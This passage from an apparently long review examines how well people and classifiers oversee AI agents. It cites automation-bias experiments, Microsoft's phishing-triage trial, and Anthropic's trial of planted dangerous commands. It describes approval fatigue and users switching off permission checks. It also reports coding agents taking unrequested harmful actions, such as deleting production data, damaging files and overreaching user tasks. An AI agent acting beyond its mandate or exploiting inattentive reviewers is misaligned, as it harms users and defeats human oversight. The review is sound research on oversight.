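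*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, shows that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. These misses are omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one of them made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

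The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced about 81%. They trusted it less than it deserved and still made errors by following it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists Skitka's possible explanations, which include a preference for the least mental effort, the tendency to work less hard when someone else shares the task, and deference to the computer as an authority.

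Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided students were right about 83 times and the unaided students about 72 times. On the 12 that it got wrong, the aided students were right fewer than six times and the unaided students almost every time. The aid was therefore a net benefit if all errors were equally harmful, but would have been a net loss if an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88. The difference could easily be that large in security, where an attacker tries to make the AI fail on the cases that matter most.

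Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

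Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes "remembered" warning signs that had not been there. An analyst who approves a wrong containment action may likewise sincerely remember seeing supporting evidence that did not exist, so the analyst's later account is weak proof that they really checked. Logs of the records the analyst opened would be stronger proof.

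Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The result gives little reason to expect that putting an analyst's name on each approval will make the analyst more careful.

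**Teams and training.** Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors and found that pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people who worked alone. The experiment had 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls while a copilot helped monitor the displays and did multiplication problems. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid also made no difference.

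The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them. Only the third kind had a clear effect. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. In their paper on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It may make people check the instructions they receive more carefully, but when the aid gives no instruction, there is nothing to prompt a check.

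The table converts the results into catch rates for both kinds of error.

| Experiment | Error by the automation | Catch rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone | Conflict not flagged | 88% | 90% with no aid |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | Malfunction not detected | 33% | Nearly 100% with no other task |
| Skitka, students working alone | Event not announced | 59% | 97% with no aid |
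| Skitka, students working alone | Wrong instruction | 35% | None possible |
| Skitka, individuals and pairs | Event not announced | 69% | No difference between individuals and pairs |
| Skitka, individuals and pairs | Wrong instruction | 46% | 57% after training about the errors, 36% after ordinary training |

An approval step can be worthwhile even with a low catch rate. A rate of 35% is still well above the roughly 14% needed to justify the step's cost in the earlier worked example, where the action could do $400,000 of harm.

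### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. A person with several tasks cannot give them all full attention, so if the automation does one task well, it makes sense to look at that task less and spend the time on the others. As long as nothing goes wrong, the person has no reason to change back, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit, so the person is looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

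On this account, automation bias works similarly. People use the aid's message instead of searching for evidence, and act on it before looking at the gauges. They may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, because their attention is on something else. The mix of causes varies with the person, the situation and the automation.

Eye-tracking data give the account some direct support. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers whose aid failed to warn them of a conflict. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

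Three of Skitka's other studies support the same conclusion. They presented written scenarios about an airplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Each scenario stated how reliable the two sources were. Participants tended to follow the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges before acting, rather than weighing them and dismissing them. If that is right, an approval request that displays the evidence against the proposed action should help more than a reminder to be careful. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants had no other tasks to do while reading them.

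Participants also preferred action in these scenarios. In the nuclear case, one source recommended shutting the reactor down and the other recommended leaving it running. Participants leaned toward a shutdown whichever source recommended it, and more strongly if mistakenly keeping the reactor running could endanger public health. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a machine faces a similar choice. If missing an attack would be a disaster, the analyst may approve isolation on weak evidence even without any special trust in the AI.

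Parasuraman and Manzey reported that both effects occur in experts as well as beginners. In their view, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The experiment with pairs seems slightly more hopeful, since explaining the errors to people cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, though they still followed 43%. A later section on keeping reviewers attentive covers a different kind of training, in which people experience the automation failing.

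### More automation, worse failures

If the problem is that people attend less to whatever the automation handles, it should get worse as the automation handles more. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) by combining data from 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes on later stages of a task, such as deciding, and when it does more of the work within a stage.

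A NASA presentation illustrates the idea with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. The aid might show all nearby aircraft, or only the one that poses the greatest threat. At a later stage, it might give the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left, or only a command to climb. In each pair, the second version leaves the pilot less to work out.

Across the 18 experiments, a higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. It also left people with a poorer grasp of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. An AI agent has passed that point if it sends an analyst a finished verdict and a proposed containment action, but not if it gathers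 the login records and leaves the conclusion to the analyst.

Most of the evidence came from simplified tasks, and the effect may be weaker in real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find it among professional operators who performed realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Such operators have years of training and many sources of information besides the automation.

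Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation and its measures made this conclusion much weaker than it seemed. Part of the difficulty is that expert operators are hard to recruit in large numbers, so a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection, which better data from simple tasks would not answer. They believe that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that averages over laboratory experiments therefore cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems.

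Incident response resembles both of the settings in this dispute. A senior analyst who moves between several consoles during a major attack has much in common with the nuclear operators, while a junior analyst who works through a queue of AI verdicts does something closer to the laboratory task. The lumberjack effect is therefore probably a better guide to routine approvals than to major incidents, although nobody in the dispute tested either.

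### Is complacency a sound concept?

In 1981, before most of the experiments were run, Earl Wiener, a specialist in cockpit automation, asked whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. Accident investigators had been applying it to crews who failed to notice that something was wrong, and it sounded more like blame than an explanation.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that seems to explain behavior but only renames it. An investigator says that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, then cites the missed failure as evidence that the operator was complacent. A label used this way can fit any accident, so no evidence could count against it.

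The criticism applies to many accident reports but less to the experiments. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended related concepts, including trust in automation, by arguing that researchers can measure them separately and use them to predict performance. Much the same is true of complacency. In the 1993 experiment, it appeared when participants had competing tasks and the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it disappeared when they had only the gauges to watch. That result and the null result in the radar experiment show that the concept can be tested against evidence.

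Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) raised a more difficult objection in *Attention and Complacency*. Calling people complacent implies that they monitor less than they should, which requires a standard for how much is enough. Someone with other duties should check a reliable system only occasionally, and will miss some failures even when checking at the best possible rate. Suppose an AI closes 400 alerts a day and the analyst has time to recheck 20 of them at random. If one of the 400 was a real attack, there is a 95% chance that the analyst won't recheck it. An investigator who knew only that the analyst had missed the attack might suspect complacency, even though the analyst had used the available time as well as anyone could.

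This objection applies to the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which measured how many failures people caught but did not establish how often they should have looked. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to define how much checking was needed. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to inspect to confirm each diagnosis, and recorded which ones each participant opened. Participants opened fewer than they needed, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened especially few.

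That answers part of the objection, because it shows that people act without the information they need to judge whether the aid is right, regardless of whether they caught the error. But the standard was complete verification, which may not be worth the time when the aid is nearly always right. The worker in Lijo's model, described earlier, sensibly stops checking an AI's drafts when errors become rare, yet Bahner and her colleagues would have counted that worker as complacent.

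Alberdi (2009) argues that terms such as "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors. Organizations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. Training might help an analyst who approves too quickly out of habit. If the analyst has too many requests to answer, the organization would do better to send fewer requests or employ more analysts.

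### From the simulator to the on-call analyst

The 1993 experiment most closely resembles the situation of a day-shift analyst who is supposed to monitor an AI that closes alerts. The analyst has other work, and the AI performs consistently. Its wrong closures produce no signal, like the malfunctions that the automated routine missed. The experiments suggest that this analyst will overlook many wrong closures, and that neither expertise nor a colleague with the same instructions will prevent this. A team that wants to catch them should probably schedule rechecking as a separate task, since people in the experiment monitored very well when they had nothing else to do.

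The payroll clerk's case at 2:04 a.m. is different because the AI wakes the on-call analyst with a single request, and the analyst may have nothing else to do except go back to sleep. Complacency, in the sense of looking elsewhere, is therefore less of a concern than commission errors like those in Skitka's experiment and the false engine fire. Like the analyst, the pilots received an alert indicating danger, and they acted on it without the confirmation they themselves considered necessary. None of these experiments tested people who had just woken up.

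Checking was also much easier in the laboratory. Skitka's students could glance at a gauge they knew was right. The analyst may have to open several systems to find out where the clerk is, and the records may be incomplete or altered by an intruder. This would tend to make the analyst's catch rate lower than the students'. But the analyst can take several minutes and telephone the clerk, whereas a gauge in Skitka's simulator returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Which difference matters more probably depends on whether the team has given the analyst a quick way to check.

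An AI agent that an organization trusts with containment should also be wrong less often than Skitka's aid, which was wrong on 12 of 100 events in a little over an hour of flying. An analyst may work with the agent for a year. The experiment with a single failure suggests that rarer failures won't be easier to catch, but it cannot show how a year of correct proposals affects an analyst's attention.

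Over that year the analyst would also learn more about some of the AI's errors than others. If the AI wrongly disables an account, its owner complains the next morning, which gives the analyst a reason to examine the next request more closely. But nobody complains when the AI wrongly closes an alert about a thief, so the analyst may not find out for weeks. Experience should therefore correct misplaced trust in the AI's proposals faster than misplaced trust in its judgment that no action is needed.

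The aids in these experiments also gave no reasons. They flagged a pair of aircraft or told the student which button to press. An agent built on a language model can send the analyst a page of argument with the relevant log entries attached. That could draw the analyst's attention to the contrary evidence, which removed the bias in Skitka's written scenarios. It could also make a wrong proposal more convincing, particularly if the agent has left out the one record showing that the clerk was on holiday.

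## Controlled trials of people checking AI verdicts and AI actions

Microsoft and Anthropic, which both sell AI agents, have tested how well people check an agent's work. Microsoft showed security analysts an agent's verdicts on suspicious emails, each with written reasons. Anthropic paid testers to approve or refuse a coding agent's proposed commands. Both companies planted errors among the items to be checked. Microsoft's analysts caught about half of the errors, and Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven.

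### Analysts and phishing verdicts

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then judge each one, although most are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that does this triage. In the study, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each sorted 25 emails as malicious or not.

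A control group of 52 analysts worked without the AI and received the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict on each email with a short justification, and received the emails it had judged malicious first. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had set it, so Bono could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. All three groups worked from screenshots, message text and lists of links. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

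The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors for the analysts to catch. To make a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the verdict to harmless and attached a justification that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, a fake message from Microsoft 365 came with the reasons the agent had given for clearing a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one false negative and one false positive made this way. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the AI's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they were shown.

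| Email | Analyst's decision | Saw the AI's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the AI called harmless | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the AI called malicious | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack that the AI flagged | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email that the AI cleared | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% |

Analysts in the control group, who judged the same emails without help, missed about 17% of the attacks. When the AI mistakenly called an attack harmless, analysts missed 46%. A mistaken verdict of "malicious" had a much smaller effect, a difference of six percentage points that was not statistically significant. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the AI's malicious verdicts.

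The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the comparison rests on 108 answers. A standard calculation from those numbers gives a range of about −13 to +25 points for the true difference, so rubber-stamping could still have been common. The trial is also slightly too small to establish that wrong "harmless" verdicts mislead analysts more than wrong "malicious" ones do. The order of the emails may have contributed to this apparent difference, because analysts who saw the verdicts always reached the planted false negative after the five flagged emails, when they may have been tired or expecting only harmless mail.

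The analysts stopped only 46% of the false positives, even if the AI's malicious verdicts had no influence on them. The control group, which did not see the AI's verdicts, did little better at 52%. The emails are hard to judge, so about half of these errors would get past an analyst even without the AI's opinion, and warning analysts about automation bias would not help with that.

The analysts also rejected 12% of the AI's correct malicious verdicts. If reviewers refused right actions at that rate, instead of the 2% assumed in the earlier worked example, the approval step would cost about $7,390 per proposal rather than $2,832. For the action that could do $400,000 of damage, a reviewer who catches 46% of wrong actions would prevent an average of $9,200 of harm per proposal, so approval would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin. Judging an email differs from approving a containment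 action, but the result suggests that mistaken refusals deserve as much attention as missed errors.

Some of the apparent automation bias in this trial was also reasonable. When the AI labeled an email harmless, analysts were less likely to flag it as malicious, whether or not it was an attack. They flagged 54% of the attacks instead of 83%, and 14% of the harmless emails instead of 35%. The analysts had been told that 95% of these verdicts were right. At that rate, an analyst with no other evidence would earn an average of 0.95 points by answering "harmless" and 0.20 by answering "malicious." An analyst who used that information sensibly would have missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, as these analysts did.

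### The resolve-benign rule

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the ones it flags, which Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol. Every analyst in the trial sorted all 25 emails, so no group worked under this protocol. Bono calculated its effect afterward by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the AI's verdicts on the rest.

Under this rule, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of their time as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the rule, which leaves analysts less to read, and 17% to their use of the verdicts and justifications. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without the AI opens eight or nine emails for each attack, while an analyst whose AI makes no mistakes would open only malicious emails.

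The figure of 6.5 assumes that the AI makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were attacks, and an AI that catches as few as 76% of attacks could catch all 11 by chance. According to Bono, Microsoft's measurements on larger samples put both the AI's recall (the share of attacks it flags) and its precision (the share of its flags that are right) close to 80%. With those figures, and if a fifth of the emails are attacks, the gain is 3.1-fold.

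True positives per minute is also an odd measure of a security tool, because its formula includes the AI's precision but not its recall. An attack that the AI wrongly closes takes none of the analyst's time, so an AI that closed nine attacks in ten would score as well as one that closed none, if their flags were equally accurate.

Bono argues that having people review the closed emails would add little protection, because reviewers mostly agree with the AI. The trial's figures can be used to test this, but the times the paper gives in seconds are almost certainly in minutes. It reports an average of 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one, with 50.5 for the full set. Nobody can open a folder, read several files and reach a verdict in two seconds. If the figures are minutes, five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones would take 50 minutes, which almost matches the 50.5 for the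 full set. The control group's figures also fit, at 57.5 minutes against a reported 56.9.

If 95% of the AI's harmless verdicts are right, five of every 100 emails it closes as harmless are attacks. Analysts who review those 100 emails and see the AI's verdicts would find 2.7 of the attacks and raise about 13 false alarms, in roughly three hours. The table gives results under different assumptions.

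| 100 closed emails | Attacks among them | Attacks found | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% harmless, reviewer sees the verdict | 5 | 2.7 | 13 | 3 hours |
| 95% harmless, reviewer works without the AI | 5 | 4.2 | 33 | 4 hours |
| 97.3% harmless, reviewer sees the verdict | 2.7 | 1.4 | 14 | 3 hours |
| 99.5% harmless, reviewer sees the verdict | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14 | 3 hours |

In the first row, each attack found takes a little over an hour of an analyst's time and comes with about five false alarms. That is worthwhile if the email would have led to a theft like that of the payroll clerk's password, but hard to justify if the company's other defenses would have stopped the attack. The third row uses the 80% accuracy figures and the share of attacks among Microsoft's reported emails. In the last row, an analyst would work for about eleven hours to find one attack, so the paper's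 conclusion looks right in that case.

Review also noticeably affects the share of all attacks that the team finds. When an AI flags 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team finds about 70% overall, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the rule does not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss, and four points is outside the band of three points either way that Bono had suggested as the test of whether recall had held up. If analysts also reviewed the closed emails, the total would rise to about 81%, making up the whole loss.

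The case for the rule therefore depends on how many of the emails that the AI closes are attacks. That number differs between organizations and can change when attackers change their methods. A SOC could estimate it by having analysts recheck a random sample of the closed emails. Analysts who don't see the AI's verdict would find more of the attacks in that sample, but they would also raise more false alarms.

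### A dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code is an Anthropic product that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer for approval before most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with "auto mode," in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), describes a trial that compared the classifier with human approval.

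A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran, whether or not the tester approved.

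The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed.

By the same counts, a person would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of these, or about 5%. People were therefore even less effective at catching the AI's errors than their overall rate suggests, probably because commands that look harmless to the classifier also tend to look harmless to people. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with the classifier's 937.

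The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier approval requests. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' drop is a direct measurement of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, most of them routine. On the $400,000 action in the worked example, a reviewer who catches 17% of errors prevents $3,400 of harm, while one who catches 5% prevents $1,000. The approval step costs $2,832 per proposal, so it would be worth having at the start of the session but not at the end.

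The decline may be partly due to differences between people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so different testers saw it early and late. Someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth request faster than someone who reads each one. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the switch, so it's unclear how much this matters.

The announcement also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, or how often the classifier blocked them during the trial. These figures matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. In tests published in March 2026 in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared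 with 11% in the trial. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Human approval of containment actions is closer to the high-stakes review that Anthropic does not recommend leaving to auto mode. The March article describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure," and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The trial did not measure how well people do that kind of review.

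### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. The March article put the rate at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. Reviewers have to be tested with planted errors to tell whether they are careful.

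The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they at least don't approve everything it shows them. A plan describes the whole task in terms the developer understands, and it comes up once, while command requests may come dozens of times. But a developer can reject a plan as clumsy or incomplete without seeing any danger in it. Nobody has yet planted a dangerous step in a plan to test whether people catch it.

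Many users also arrange to see fewer requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A team that works this way has something close to full automation, without the classifier, even if its official process includes an approval gate.

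People who carefully review an AI's code may still approve its actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more requests. These are self-reports, and people may understate habits they consider careless.

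*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and the pressure to keep working rather than to growing trust in the agent. This matters for any system that uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do alone. If a SOC lets its agent isolate machines without asking because analysts approved the last 200 requests, it may be relying on approvals that analysts gave without properly considering them.

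Requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files, so a more attentive user might still have approved it. For example, running a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving the request lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

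Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison used real work, but users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing different and riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

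### Why the catch rates differ

People sometimes reject many of the actions they are asked to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial that had no company funding. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

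The rate depended heavily on the action. Only 12% of participants refused an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight, while 79% refused the public post. Between 65% and 68% refused each of the other five actions, including reading private messages and deleting an old timesheet. Participants seem to have judged an action more by whether they would mind it than by whether they had asked for it. An analyst could make the same mistake by approving a step that looks sensible but has nothing to do with the incident, such as resetting a second account.

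| Trial | Reviewers | Planted error | How common such errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | People without a software background | Action beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Bono | Security analysts | Attack called harmless | 1 of 20 cleared emails | 54% |
| Bono | Security analysts | Harmless email called malicious | 1 of 5 flagged emails | 46% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers | Dangerous command | 1 per session | 14% |

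Two differences between the trials probably explain much of the gap in their results. Errors were common in Yan's and Microsoft's trials, which gave reviewers a reason to keep looking, while Anthropic's testers might see dozens of safe commands before the dangerous one. Yan's and Microsoft's reviewers also had no other work, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted by each request while trying to finish a coding task. Competing tasks also made people check less well in the simulator experiments of the 1990s.

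Reducing the number of requests did not help by itself. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight harmless actions on its own and asked the participants about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than those who had to answer all 18 requests. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

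An on-call analyst woken at night to review one AI request resembles Yan's participants or Microsoft's analysts more than Anthropic's testers. The same analyst is in roughly the testers' position when reviewing the fiftieth request of a large attack while also writing reports and taking phone calls. An organization shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on a quiet night will hold during a large attack.

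Each company's trial supports something the company wanted to do. Microsoft's product already closed harmless emails without review, and Bono's paper recommends doing so. Anthropic published its trial in the announcement of its new default, and that default also makes it easier to leave its models running for hours. Each company chose which errors to plant and which results to report. Microsoft's paper gives enough detail to question its conclusion. The Anthropic trial is harder to check because the announcement does not list the commands or describe how much experience the testers had.

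Planting the errors could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's real mistakes would often be more subtle, so people might catch even fewer. But the testers had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose database is at risk, or an analyst who will have to explain an outage to the hospital's doctors, has more reason to read carefully before approving. Microsoft's false negatives were attacks the agent had recognized. The attacks it really misses are presumably better disguised, and an analyst working alone would also be less likely to recognize them.

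Neither trial followed anyone for longer than a work session, which is typical of the field. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 papers on randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behavior changes with repeated use. They distinguish three effects: the effect of first using a tool, the effect of having become used to it, and the effect on a person's own skill once the tool is gone. To measure all three, they propose introducing the tool to different people at different times and later withdrawing it from some of them. A SOC could do this with its own analysts to learn whether their catch rate changes over a year.

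### People and AI together against the better of the two

An approval gate is one way to combine a person with an AI, and many studies have tested whether such combinations outperform either one alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results, mostly from studies of AI that predates today's language models. The combinations did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

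They have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the estimates. Its October 2026 figures, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The system reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
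|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate comes from only 171 results because most studies didn't measure how the AI would have performed alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that an AI helps analysts, but not that adding analysts improves on the AI's own performance.

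Microsoft's trial follows the same pattern. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number, which is 1 for a perfect system. Analysts working alone scored 0.53. Under the resolve-benign rule, with an AI that has a precision and recall of 80%, the analysts and the AI together scored 0.77, while the AI alone would have scored 0.80. The analysts removed enough false alarms to raise precision to 88%, but they also rejected real attacks, which lowered recall to 70%.

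However, the F1 score doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. If a false alarm leads to shutting down a hospital server, raising precision from 80% to 88% may be well worth a few more missed phishing emails. The pooled figures have the same limitation, because they measure average performance, while an approval step exists mainly to prevent rare disasters. They give reason to doubt that adding a person automatically improves an AI's decisions, but they are weaker evidence about whether a particular approval step is worthwhile.

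The individual results also vary enormously. Combinations more often beat, or came closer to beating, both the person alone and the AI alone when the two handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to designs that divide the work by stage. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. They also warn that the AI agents running the analysis can misread studies, and that their own checks on those agents were small.

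### Experts on familiar work

Many experiments on automation bias tested students or online workers rather than professionals such as SOC analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who analyze data with an AI's help. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Most of the nine had recruited online workers who wanted to finish quickly, or had given experts an unfamiliar task. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

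Professional training may have a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong and the case was easy, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The difference might be smaller on hard cases, where training gives less certainty about the right answer.

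*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports an encouraging case from a working SOC, where an AI assistant and the analysts agreed on 72 tickets and reached opposite verdicts on seven. In all seven, the AI had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. The AI was plainly wrong on one of them. The alert contained a reference link about a known password-stealing program, and the AI reported the program as if it were on the machine, even though its own draft noted that no matching activity had been found there. Either verdict was defensible on the other six. But the comparison cannot reveal an attack that both the AI and the analyst judged harmless. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed attacks that the AI had judged harmless much more often when they saw its verdict.

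That trial is the main reason not to rely on expertise. Its participants were paid professional analysts doing a routine part of their job, and a wrong "harmless" verdict still raised their misses from 17% to 46%. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when a computer marked suspicious areas for them. An aid that fails to mark a cancer reduces skilled readers' accuracy the most, because they would have caught more of those cancers alone.

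Experts may also defer to an AI without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal analysis examined a dataset with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a program. At each of four decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Because both options were reasonable, the result is little evidence of whether the specialists would have accepted a wrong one.

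When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. This affects how far an organization can trust its approval records. If an analyst approves an ambiguous containment action and logs the agent's argument without mentioning the agent, an auditor cannot tell that the reason came from the AI.

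## Benchmarks of AI that triages and repairs without a person

A reviewer's catch rate matters more when the AI makes more errors. Researchers estimate the AI's error rate with benchmarks, where they let it work alone on recorded attacks or deliberately broken systems and compare its decisions with known answers. In benchmarks from 2026, common agent designs missed a large share of attacks, and many unsupervised repairs failed or did damage. Designs that restrict what the AI may do alone had much lower error rates, in some cases largely because they passed more of the work to people.

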